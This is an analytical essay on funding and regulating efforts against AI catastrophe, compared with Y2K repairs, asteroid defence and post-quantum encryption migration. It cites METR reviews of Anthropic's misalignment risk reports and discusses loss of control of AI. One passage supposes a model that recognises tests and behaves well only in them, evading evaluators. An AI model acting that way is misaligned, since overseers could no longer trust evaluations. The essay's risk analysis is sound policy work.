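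In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. If so, their conclusion may not hold for the next model. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

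METR reached similar conclusions about AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

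METR's evidence is harder to check than an asteroid's orbit, which any observatory can calculate. Anthropic could veto the October review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators much more access, then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had seen the evidence but were very uncertain how to interpret it.

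### Government money

Britain announced a package in October 2026 that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at about £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the main items.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats | £165 million |
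| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| A centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in vital computer systems | £70 million |
| AI tools for defending against cyberattacks | £60 million |

These add up to £415 million. The total also covers help for British AI companies, so it overstates what the government will spend on security. The AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release, receives a fifth of the £600 million. The Treasury did not give the institute's existing budget or say how many years the extra money must last, so nobody can work out a yearly figure from the announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free credits for their models, which will probably cost the companies less than that to provide.

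The Treasury justified the package mainly by economic growth, arguing that the UK would gain from AI only if its infrastructure could withstand the threats. It gave no probability of disaster or estimate of expected loss. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests, which had put governments under pressure to act.

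The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. In September 2025 Chevalier observed that Congress and the president had kept the money for planetary defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

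She offered a reason why any one country might spend too little. If AI could kill everyone, a country that pays for safety research also protects the others, which can then leave it to pay. Asteroid defence has the same problem. AI adds another, because a country that slows its own companies gives foreign ones a chance to earn the money instead, perhaps by taking greater risks.

The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law. In 2024 the European Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. Their salaries are a poor measure of what Europe spends on preventing an AI catastrophe, because the office also promotes the use of AI and handles many lesser risks.

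### Foundations and company foundations

Private donors paid for research on AI catastrophes before governments did. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research. That figure came from the funder itself, unlike estimates of total spending, but it was a plan and covered only one round of grants.

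Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made one of the smaller grants, $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute in Washington, to study how the US government could detect early warnings and respond to incidents. The charity's *Building global resilience to AI risks* compares the danger to a fire: a careful owner tries to prevent one, but also buys a smoke alarm and extinguishers. Most money for AI safety goes to prevention, so Founders Pledge looked for neglected ways to cope after somebody has released a dangerous system. It expects such measures to be useful against pandemics and other disasters too. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour this kind of preparation, although they think an AI takeover far less likely.

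Much larger sums now come from the companies' own success. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but did not announce how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic recently gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. If this means 5 percent of the whole company, the gift is worth at least $4 billion, since Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling part of itself. But a public benefit fund can spend on many things besides AI risk, and the gift's value will change with the share price.

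### What the companies give up

A company's spending on safety is hard to separate from its ordinary costs. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, reduces one kind of danger but also makes the model easier to sell. Promises of resources can also be misleading. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, but it dissolved the team the following year.

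Companies also pay by giving up business. Mowshowitz reproduces a reply in which Amodei listed such sacrifices to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Amodei said Anthropic had supported a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocked many biological questions, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese companies and quarrelled with the US Department of War. Calvin gave counterexamples, saying that Anthropic had agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe.

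Amodei did not say how much any of the sacrifices cost. He saw the computing deals as ordinary business and defended dropping the commitment as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz thinks the costs were real, but he also thinks other considerations forced some of the decisions.

Amodei justifies the approach as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. He described one way this works in his November essay, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits chose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon became more interested in the practice. This account is believable for small improvements, but much less so for a sacrifice large enough to make a company lose its place at the front, because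 on Amodei's theory a company needs that place to have much influence.

David Karpf, a critic of the industry, makes a related objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believes Amodei is sincerely concerned, but he doesn't think any company can be trusted to restrain itself against its own interests, and he notes that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling its shares. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to banking supervisors, and Karpf replies that supervisors have an effect because the government can punish banks that ignore them.

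### The sums side by side

No one has a reliable total for spending on AI catastrophe, because the sums cover different periods and many pay for other things too.

| Money | Amount | How the figure was made |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 | up to $10 million | A ceiling set by Congress |
| One round of Open Philanthropy grants, 2025 | about $40 million | The funder's plan |
| Extra money for Britain's AI Security Institute | $161 million | Government announcement, no period given |
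| US planetary defence, 2025 | about $300 million | Chevalier, from NASA's budget request |
| US planetary defence, 2015–2024 | under $2 billion | Chevalier's rough addition of yearly budgets |
| Anthropic's sale of shares | $81 billion | The amount raised |
| Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power | $500 billion | Calvin's figure, spread over unstated years |

Spread over four years, Britain's extra $161 million would come to about $40 million a year, roughly what NASA spends on searching for asteroids from the ground. Anthropic's computing agreements are worth about 3,000 times as much as the whole British increase. The comparison is crude, since preparing for advanced AI doesn't need to cost as much as building it, but the public money is still very small next to the investment, or next to the 1 percent of GDP that Jones saw a case for spending.

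### What companies must disclose by law

Three sets of rules now require companies to provide information about catastrophic risk. They cost the public little because the companies have to do the work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each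 violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a very large company, the European fine could be thousands of times the Californian one. But the safety documents companies prepare under the European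 rules go mainly to the AI Office, while in California the public can read the plans.

These laws require companies to write a plan, publish or submit it, and follow it, but mostly let each company decide how strict the plan is. Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with such rules was weaker than its voluntary policy and contained nothing binding about using models inside the company. Anthropic may well have had a sensible legal reason, since companies tend to promise less when they can be fined for breaking a promise.

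It is also unclear whether the US Congress will override the state laws. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply. The federal rules he proposes would go much further than disclosure, with compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and a power to block dangerous models.

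### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had caused the decision. Amodei wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions. OpenAI had paused training earlier, and its head, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced it to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

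Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing the news agency, wrote that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to cost them much.

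Lifland's team estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they thought slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues, so it can make up most of the lost time. Lifland's team was more hopeful about a second measure in the same essay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the Lifland team's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

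| Measure | Forecast by | What is postponed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

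The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. The effect is still modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and these delays are all much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

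The forecasts agree partly because they share a model, which assumes that AI will speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, and the forecasters themselves say the range of possible results is wide. Lifland also wants a full pause, which gives him some reason to regard lesser measures as inadequate, though he published his assumptions and supported several of Amodei's proposals.

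The estimate of two to three days also covers only part of what Anthropic says it gained from the pause. If the six weeks produced better protection against theft, they could be worthwhile even if they did not delay dangerous capabilities at all. Their value then depends on whether Anthropic would have made the improvements anyway, and on whether the pause was real. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done in any case.

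Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic for not stopping altogether. Suppose the company believes there is an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it leads, but only a 60 percent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. The reasoning is valid, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none stops. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave much the same reason for wanting governments to act.

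Outsiders may be able to check some of this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team roughly the access of an employee, and it accepted that evaluators should not own its shares. METR could therefore find out whether security improved during the six weeks, but how much of the answer the public sees will depend partly on what Anthropic removes.

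## Which funding methods carry over to AI

Seven features helped fund Y2K repairs or asteroid defence: a fixed date, a known repair, a countable measure of progress, private losses that made firms pay, an existing budget to draw on, a named coordinator, and protection for people who disclosed what they knew. Writers who compare AI with Y2K usually focus on one or two of these, and whether they find the comparison encouraging depends largely on which ones they pick.

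### Y2K as practice and as a warning

The most hopeful comparison is Darmani's *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*. Darmani, a specialist in programming tools, watched a talk by Martyn Thomas and concluded that in the 1990s the world had faced a looming technical catastrophe and dealt with it. He gave the world's response to Covid-19 an F and asked what had made the difference. The Y2K bug did not change, so the work had a definite end, and a bank that repaired its programs did not face a new variant a few months later. Anyone could also set a clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing.

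These are good explanations of why people acted on Y2K, but they weaken the comparison with AI, which has none of these advantages. Criminals who misuse AI can change their methods, and nobody can set a clock forward to test a model two generations from now. Darmani also accepts Thomas's view that the repairs averted a disaster, which is the most disputed claim about Y2K.

One reader's reply to Darmani is more useful for budgeting. The reader noted that firms had about three years to spread the cost of Y2K and had to repair each system only once, whereas governments had about three weeks to decide on Covid measures, which people then had to keep up indefinitely. Companies had also dealt with acid rain and ozone damage through one-off investments, the reader added. AI safety work is a continuing cost because every new model needs testing.

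Bryan's blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (2026) lists differences instead. Some bear directly on funding: AI has no deadline, nobody knows how to fix the problem, and its dangers are harder to explain to a senator than "the computer thinks it's 1900". Others, such as people's emotional attachment to chatbots, have little to do with funding. The point about senators is only half right, because they understood the date fault but Robert Bennett still had to invent a 40 percent chance that the power grid would fail. Bryan also overlooks forecasters such as Paul Christiano, who fears a takeover within a year, when he says that AI risk is always "five years away".

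Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, cites Y2K as a warning against alarm, arguing that talk of AI wiping out humanity may distract people from duller dangers. He traces the spread of the two-digit year to American standards of 1968 and 1971. The 1968 standard normally used two digits but allowed four when records covered more than one century. Loeb concludes that societies come to depend on computers through small choices like this one, and he sees AI entering banking, telecommunications, and oil and gas in the same way. That is a good reason to list where banks and power companies rely on AI, and nearly every Y2K method would work for that job. Loeb's argument doesn't help anyone judge whether AI could escape human control, and he doesn't claim that it does.

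Quiggin compared Y2K with climate change rather than AI in *An echo of Y2K* (2009), but his standard is useful for AI too. He complained that governments made the big Y2K decisions without any serious scientific study, and that Y2K had no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. AI now has a rough equivalent in the *International AI Safety Report*. By Quiggin's standard, AI policy has a better basis than Y2K policy had, although the report's experts have far less evidence to assess than climate scientists do and still disagree about whether the main danger exists.

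### The seven features compared

| Feature | Millennium bug | Asteroids | Advanced AI | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 1 January 2000 | None, only a target in law | None | Fails |
| Known repair | Correct the dates and test | Deflection, which NASA has tried once | Patches for software flaws, nothing proven against loss of control | Holds in part |
| Countable progress | Systems ready | Share of objects found | Flaws patched, but no count of the danger left | Holds in part |
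| Private losses | Firms lost business if systems failed | None | Firms pay for small failures but could not cover a catastrophe | Holds in part |
| Existing budget | Ordinary computer budgets | Human spaceflight | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, economic growth | Holds |
| Named coordinator | John Koskinen | One full-time official | Small testing institutes | Holds in part |
| Protected disclosure | The 1998 disclosure law | Astronomers publish orbits | Companies control most of what outsiders learn | Holds in part |

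Managers preparing for the millennium bug could plan backwards from 1 January 2000, and they knew that the spending would stop soon afterwards. For AI, forecasts range from months to decades. A government can set its own deadline, but the 2005 asteroid law shows that this achieves little without money. Some AI companies instead require a safeguard once a model reaches a certain ability. This avoids guessing the year, but somebody has to notice when a model reaches that ability, and a threshold that may be crossed unnoticed puts little pressure on a budget. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

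Officials can estimate the cost of dealing with a threat when they know how to fix it. Y2K teams could estimate theirs at a dollar per line of code, and Chevalier thinks safely deflecting an asteroid found years ahead may eventually be almost certain to work. She considers the technology for reducing AI risk much less developed and harder to define. Funding to prevent loss of control of AI therefore mostly pays for research, and nobody can say how much research is enough.

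Misuse is easier to prepare for, because people know how to patch a software flaw or look for a new virus. Officials find it easier to pay for dangers they know how to handle, whether or not those are the largest. This probably helps to explain why biosecurity and cyber defence received £295 million of the £415 million that the Treasury itemised in Britain's October package.

Some progress against misuse can also be counted. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found flaws in open-source software. Checkers had confirmed 1,094 of them as serious, but developers had fixed only 97 flaws. An official could track both numbers every month, much as the White House tracked critical systems before 2000.

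Nobody has such a count for loss of control, but evaluators could borrow the method astronomers use to estimate how many asteroids they have missed. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 40 kinds of dangerous behaviour, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The total is then probably about

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two teams have found 50 behaviours between them, so about 10 remain. This estimate will be too low if some behaviours are hard for any tester to see, just as two telescopes may miss the same dark asteroid. The problem would be especially serious if a model recognised tests and behaved well in them, because both teams could find nothing.

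Without a count, voters have little evidence for judging the risk. Chevalier expects people's difficulty in judging small probabilities to be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroids, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is subjective. The estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell sharply within days as observations came in, and anyone could follow the change. No observation has yet settled a disagreement about AI catastrophe in this way.

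A demonstration can sometimes win funding when an estimate of probability can't. In a comment on Quiggin's post, a programmer at a grocery company recalled that the head of its Y2K project won over senior managers by setting test systems to the end of 1999 and showing that the company could no longer issue invoices or take deliveries. Britain's AI package likewise followed security incidents during tests of AI models. Demonstrations like these prove that something can go wrong, but not how often it will or how bad it could get.

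Companies paid for most Y2K work to avoid losses of their own, but that incentive covers only part of the danger from AI. An AI company whose model leaks customers' data will lose customers, so it has a reason to prevent leaks. It has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage. The safeguard would save society $5 billion on average. It would save the shareholders of a $500 billion company only $500 million on average, so they would lose money by paying for it. Competition adds to the problem, because safeguards may also delay the product.

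Attaching the work to an existing budget is the easiest method to copy. Dreier's account of asteroid defence suggests the method works even when the larger programme later collapses, since NASA kept its search money after abandoning the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. Cybersecurity, defence and biosecurity budgets can all pay for some work on AI. But the money then follows the larger programme's priorities. Much of the Y2K emergency money went on new office equipment, and Britain justified its AI package on grounds of economic growth. Work on loss of control of AI is a natural fit for few budgets outside the AI companies.

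A government could appoint an AI coordinator quickly and at little cost. Like John Koskinen, who coordinated the US response to the millennium bug, the coordinator would have no authority over private firms but could collect incident reports and publish progress. Koskinen was asking firms to protect their own business, which they mostly wanted to do anyway. Asking AI companies to slow down would be much harder, because a company that agreed might fall behind one that refused.

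The 1998 disclosure law is also worth copying, but protected reports about AI would often have to go to a regulator or an approved evaluator instead of the public. A notice that a valve controller would fail in 2000 was useful to almost nobody except the controller's owners. A description of how to break into a power company's computers with an AI model could help an attacker, and details of how a company trains its models could help a competitor. The 1998 law also let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law. AI companies that agreed to delay their models would probably need wider protection, because they would be withholding a product from customers.

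### Replacing the world's encryption

Governments are now paying to move to post-quantum encryption, a case that falls between Y2K and AI because the repair is known but the date isn't. Most encryption on the internet relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. A large quantum computer, which exploits the physics of very small particles, could solve some of them quickly. TechTarget's *Is post-quantum cryptography the next Y2K?* points out that nobody knows when one will exist. Post-quantum encryption relies on problems that experts believe even quantum computers can't solve.

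An unknown date matters less here than one might expect, because spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. The Hacker News (2026) calls this risk "harvest now, decrypt later". Information is in danger if

years it must stay secret + years the change takes > years until the machine exists

If an agency finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption at the end of 2030, and its records must stay secret for 25 years, they are safe only if nobody builds a quantum computer that can break the old encryption before the end of 2055. Officials can therefore justify starting now without predicting when such a computer will be built. This argument only partly carries over to AI. A long lead time is a good reason to start early, but nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, or whether more money would shorten that time.

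In June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which cites the risk of harvested data. Agencies must now protect the secret keys of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and replace digital signatures, which prove that a message or program is genuine, by the end of 2031. The previous target for the whole government was 2035. National security systems have a separate timetable.

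The order borrowed several methods from Y2K. According to Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* (PQC is post-quantum cryptography), each agency had 30 days to name someone to lead the work. Agencies must list where they use encryption, and a pilot project is due to finish by the end of 2027. Unlike early Y2K budgets, these steps should reveal some of the costs before most agencies have to pay them.

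The order provided no new money. Agencies are to carry it out as their budgets allow and save money by buying tools together, so the work competes with their other security spending. In this respect it looks more like the 2005 asteroid law than the Y2K emergency fund. But the result will probably be better than it was for NASA's asteroid search, because agencies have equipment to replace anyway and are protecting their own secrets.

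The repair itself came into question on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published mathematical results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattices. These are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the main American post-quantum standards are based on them. Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new quantum attack would need far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. Breaking even the weakest version of the standards with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

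The attack changed the long-term outlook by showing that if engineers strengthened the standards by enlarging one part of the mathematics, security would grow much more slowly than they had believed. The present standards gain strength in a different way, so the finding does not affect them directly, but the experts expected the attack to improve. They advised governments to continue moving away from today's encryption, because a far smaller quantum computer would break it, and to design systems in which any single method could be replaced quickly. Other results in the same set strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice encryption. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the company saw no current real-world risk.

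Two days later officials had a more urgent message. AI companies had privately told the American government about discoveries that affect encryption already in use. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology firms wanted everyone to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quoted the American agencies as saying that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The head of Britain's cybersecurity agency called for both speed and "a measured approach".

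The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secret communications, warned that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Manufacturers often build the encryption that checks a device's software into the hardware, so the owner can't update it. Choosing the right device costs little extra when buying and may save the price of a replacement. This was the officials' best argument, and it did not depend on how soon anyone could break the encryption. It is stronger than Bennett's argument in 1999, when he wanted to make sure nobody could blame a failure on Congress.

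Outsiders could not check the claim of urgency because the discoveries were secret. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. In gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the security executive Keenan Skelly said that the NSA was recommending the same encryption as before and that only the timeline had changed. She warned that most organisations had not budgeted for replacing their equipment.

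### The rush to patch software

Some people compared the flood of software flaws that AI found in 2026 to Y2K, but most chose other images. Dash (2026) argued in an April blog post, *Y2K 2.0*, that every organisation would again have to update its systems at once, but this time nobody knew which systems were faulty or "what date the new millennium starts". Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, counted 25 names for the flood, 19 of which referred to an apocalypse, Armageddon or a natural disaster.

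The work resembles Y2K in scale. By 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been made public in 2026, over double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the ones that Anthropic's model had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, the American air traffic agency and JPMorgan Chase, among others, which suggested that the patches were breaking things. Hurried Y2K repairs also broke the Pentagon's satellite system.

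Dash expected little competent leadership from Washington, and thought private firms, universities and local governments would have to coordinate the work. The June order and the December warnings suggest he was too pessimistic, at least about encryption. His worry about open-source software is harder to dismiss. In the 1990s, companies such as Microsoft could pay to fix the programs they sold. Today, volunteers maintain much of the code everyone shares, and no single firm loses enough from a flaw in it to pay for the whole repair. Dash thought the money pledged to help the volunteers was small compared with the sums going into AI companies.

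In August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then an official at the American cybersecurity agency, gave a reason to avoid dramatic names for threats. She thought people found it harder to act on a serious threat that had a silly name and sounded unsolvable. Astronomers had much the same difficulty with the "giggle factor".

### Selling the warning and the danger

Quiggin wrote that the consultants who advised on Y2K had "an obvious axe to grind". Greater fear helped them sell more repairs, so a sensible manager could discount what they said. Companies that sell encryption tools have a similar interest today. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, one of the vendors that Otto interviewed, called the NSA's warning "yet another wake-up call" for organisations to start migrating.

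AI companies' interests are more complicated, because they warn about the danger while building the technology that creates it. A warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful also advertises the product, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than large companies. But warnings also invite regulation and lawsuits, and a company wants customers to believe that its current model is safe. Anthropic's statement that its own models pose little risk therefore deserves more suspicion than its support for laws that would bind it. Bryan also noticed that the Y2K consultants' business ended when the date passed, whereas a company can go on selling both fear of superintelligence and superintelligence itself for as long as people will pay.

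The conflict of interest matters less when outsiders can check the claim. Anthropic might have gained publicity by exaggerating its attack on encryption, but other cryptographers could assess the results and say how far they were from a practical threat. Estimates of the risk that a model will escape control are much harder to check, and METR has had to leave out evidence that Anthropic removed. Dash wanted public servants with no profit motive to make the most serious decisions about releasing such models. He thought it was luck that the company furthest ahead that April was fairly careful.

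The companies' double role also gives governments a possible source of money that asteroid defence lacks, because they could charge AI companies for the danger the companies may be creating. A levy of 0.1 percent on the $500 billion of computing power that Anthropic has reportedly agreed to buy would raise $500 million. Spread over ten years, that would be $50 million a year, five times the $10 million ceiling that Congress set in fiscal 2024 for CAISI, the American government's AI testing unit. The levy would remove the conflict of interest only if someone other than the companies decided how to spend it.

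### Free-riding and rivals

A reader of Quiggin's post argued that Y2K had "no free-rider problem", because each organisation had strong reasons to repair its own computers whatever anyone else did. This is mostly right, although other readers pointed out that auditors, regulators and government buyers also pushed firms to act. Asteroid defence does have a free-rider problem, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone it might have hit.

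Chevalier uses this difference to question Jones's comparison with Covid-19. Governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first, but a country that pays to prevent an AI catastrophe can't keep the benefit for itself. She estimates that Europe spends about half as much per head on asteroid defence as the United States, roughly in line with its lower incomes, and that other countries spend almost nothing. This slightly understates the efforts of China and Japan, which are planning missions. Asteroid defence still gets funded despite the free-riding because one rich country can afford to pay for most of it.

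The spending Jones proposed would be expensive. His model has no separate governments, but we can use his central figures to estimate what would happen if it did. Suppose the world has four equal blocs, each caring only about its own people, and the danger depends on their total spending.

| Arrangement | Share of GDP each paying bloc spends |
|---|---|
| The four agree on what is best for all of them | 15.8% |
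| One bloc pays and the others pay nothing | 1.4% |
| Each pays what suits it, given what the others pay | 0.6% |

In the last arrangement, the risk of extinction would fall from 1 percent to about 0.98 percent, compared with 0.67 percent under the agreement. If the risk began below about 0.95 percent, no bloc acting for itself would pay anything. The exact figures depend on Jones's guess about how much spending reduces the risk, but the gap between the first row and the other two would remain large under most reasonable guesses.

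Countries that benefited from NASA's asteroid search without paying for it did not increase the danger, but rivals in AI could. Chevalier thinks poorer countries, which would gain most from immediate growth, might be especially tempted to take more risk if the United States slowed its AI companies. This is a reason to treat research and restraint differently. Published safety research makes everyone a little safer even if only one country pays for it, but a country that holds back its own companies without an agreement with its rivals may only change who builds the dangerous system. Chevalier notes that countries have cooperated on asteroids, with American scientists taking part in Europe's Hera mission, but that efforts to do the same for AI are new and controversial.

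### Two cases that ended quietly

Y2K and asteroid defence have involved no disasters, so they are poor guides to the harm from doing too little. Italy and Russia prepared less for Y2K than the United States, but every industrial country did something. Small failures, such as the wrong Down's syndrome results in nine British hospitals, give some evidence of that harm, but they can't show how much a large failure would have caused.

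A quiet outcome is also weaker evidence against a threat than it seems. Suppose someone in 1999 thought it equally likely that a poorly prepared country had a 30 percent or a 1 percent chance of serious disruption. A quiet New Year in one such country should reduce their belief in the higher figure from 50 percent to about 41 percent. Quiet in four countries would reduce it to about 20 percent if their risks were independent. But the risks were linked, because the countries ran much of the same American software and received the same fixes, so the right answer lies between 20 and 41 percent. For asteroids, a quiet century is almost no evidence about the risk, since an impact by an object of 140 metres or more was unlikely anyway.

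The problem is worse for a danger that might kill everyone. Nobody would be left to study such a disaster, so every historical case is one that humanity survived. A long record of false alarms about the end of the world would look the same whether or not the next alarm was false.

A fairer set of cases would include dangers that struck after people had prepared too little, such as Covid-19. But a set made only of disasters would mislead in the other direction, because hindsight makes every warning before a disaster look wise. The hardest cases to collect are warnings that people ignored and that came to nothing. These rarely leave an official report or a budget, so nobody knows how often ignoring a warning was the right decision.
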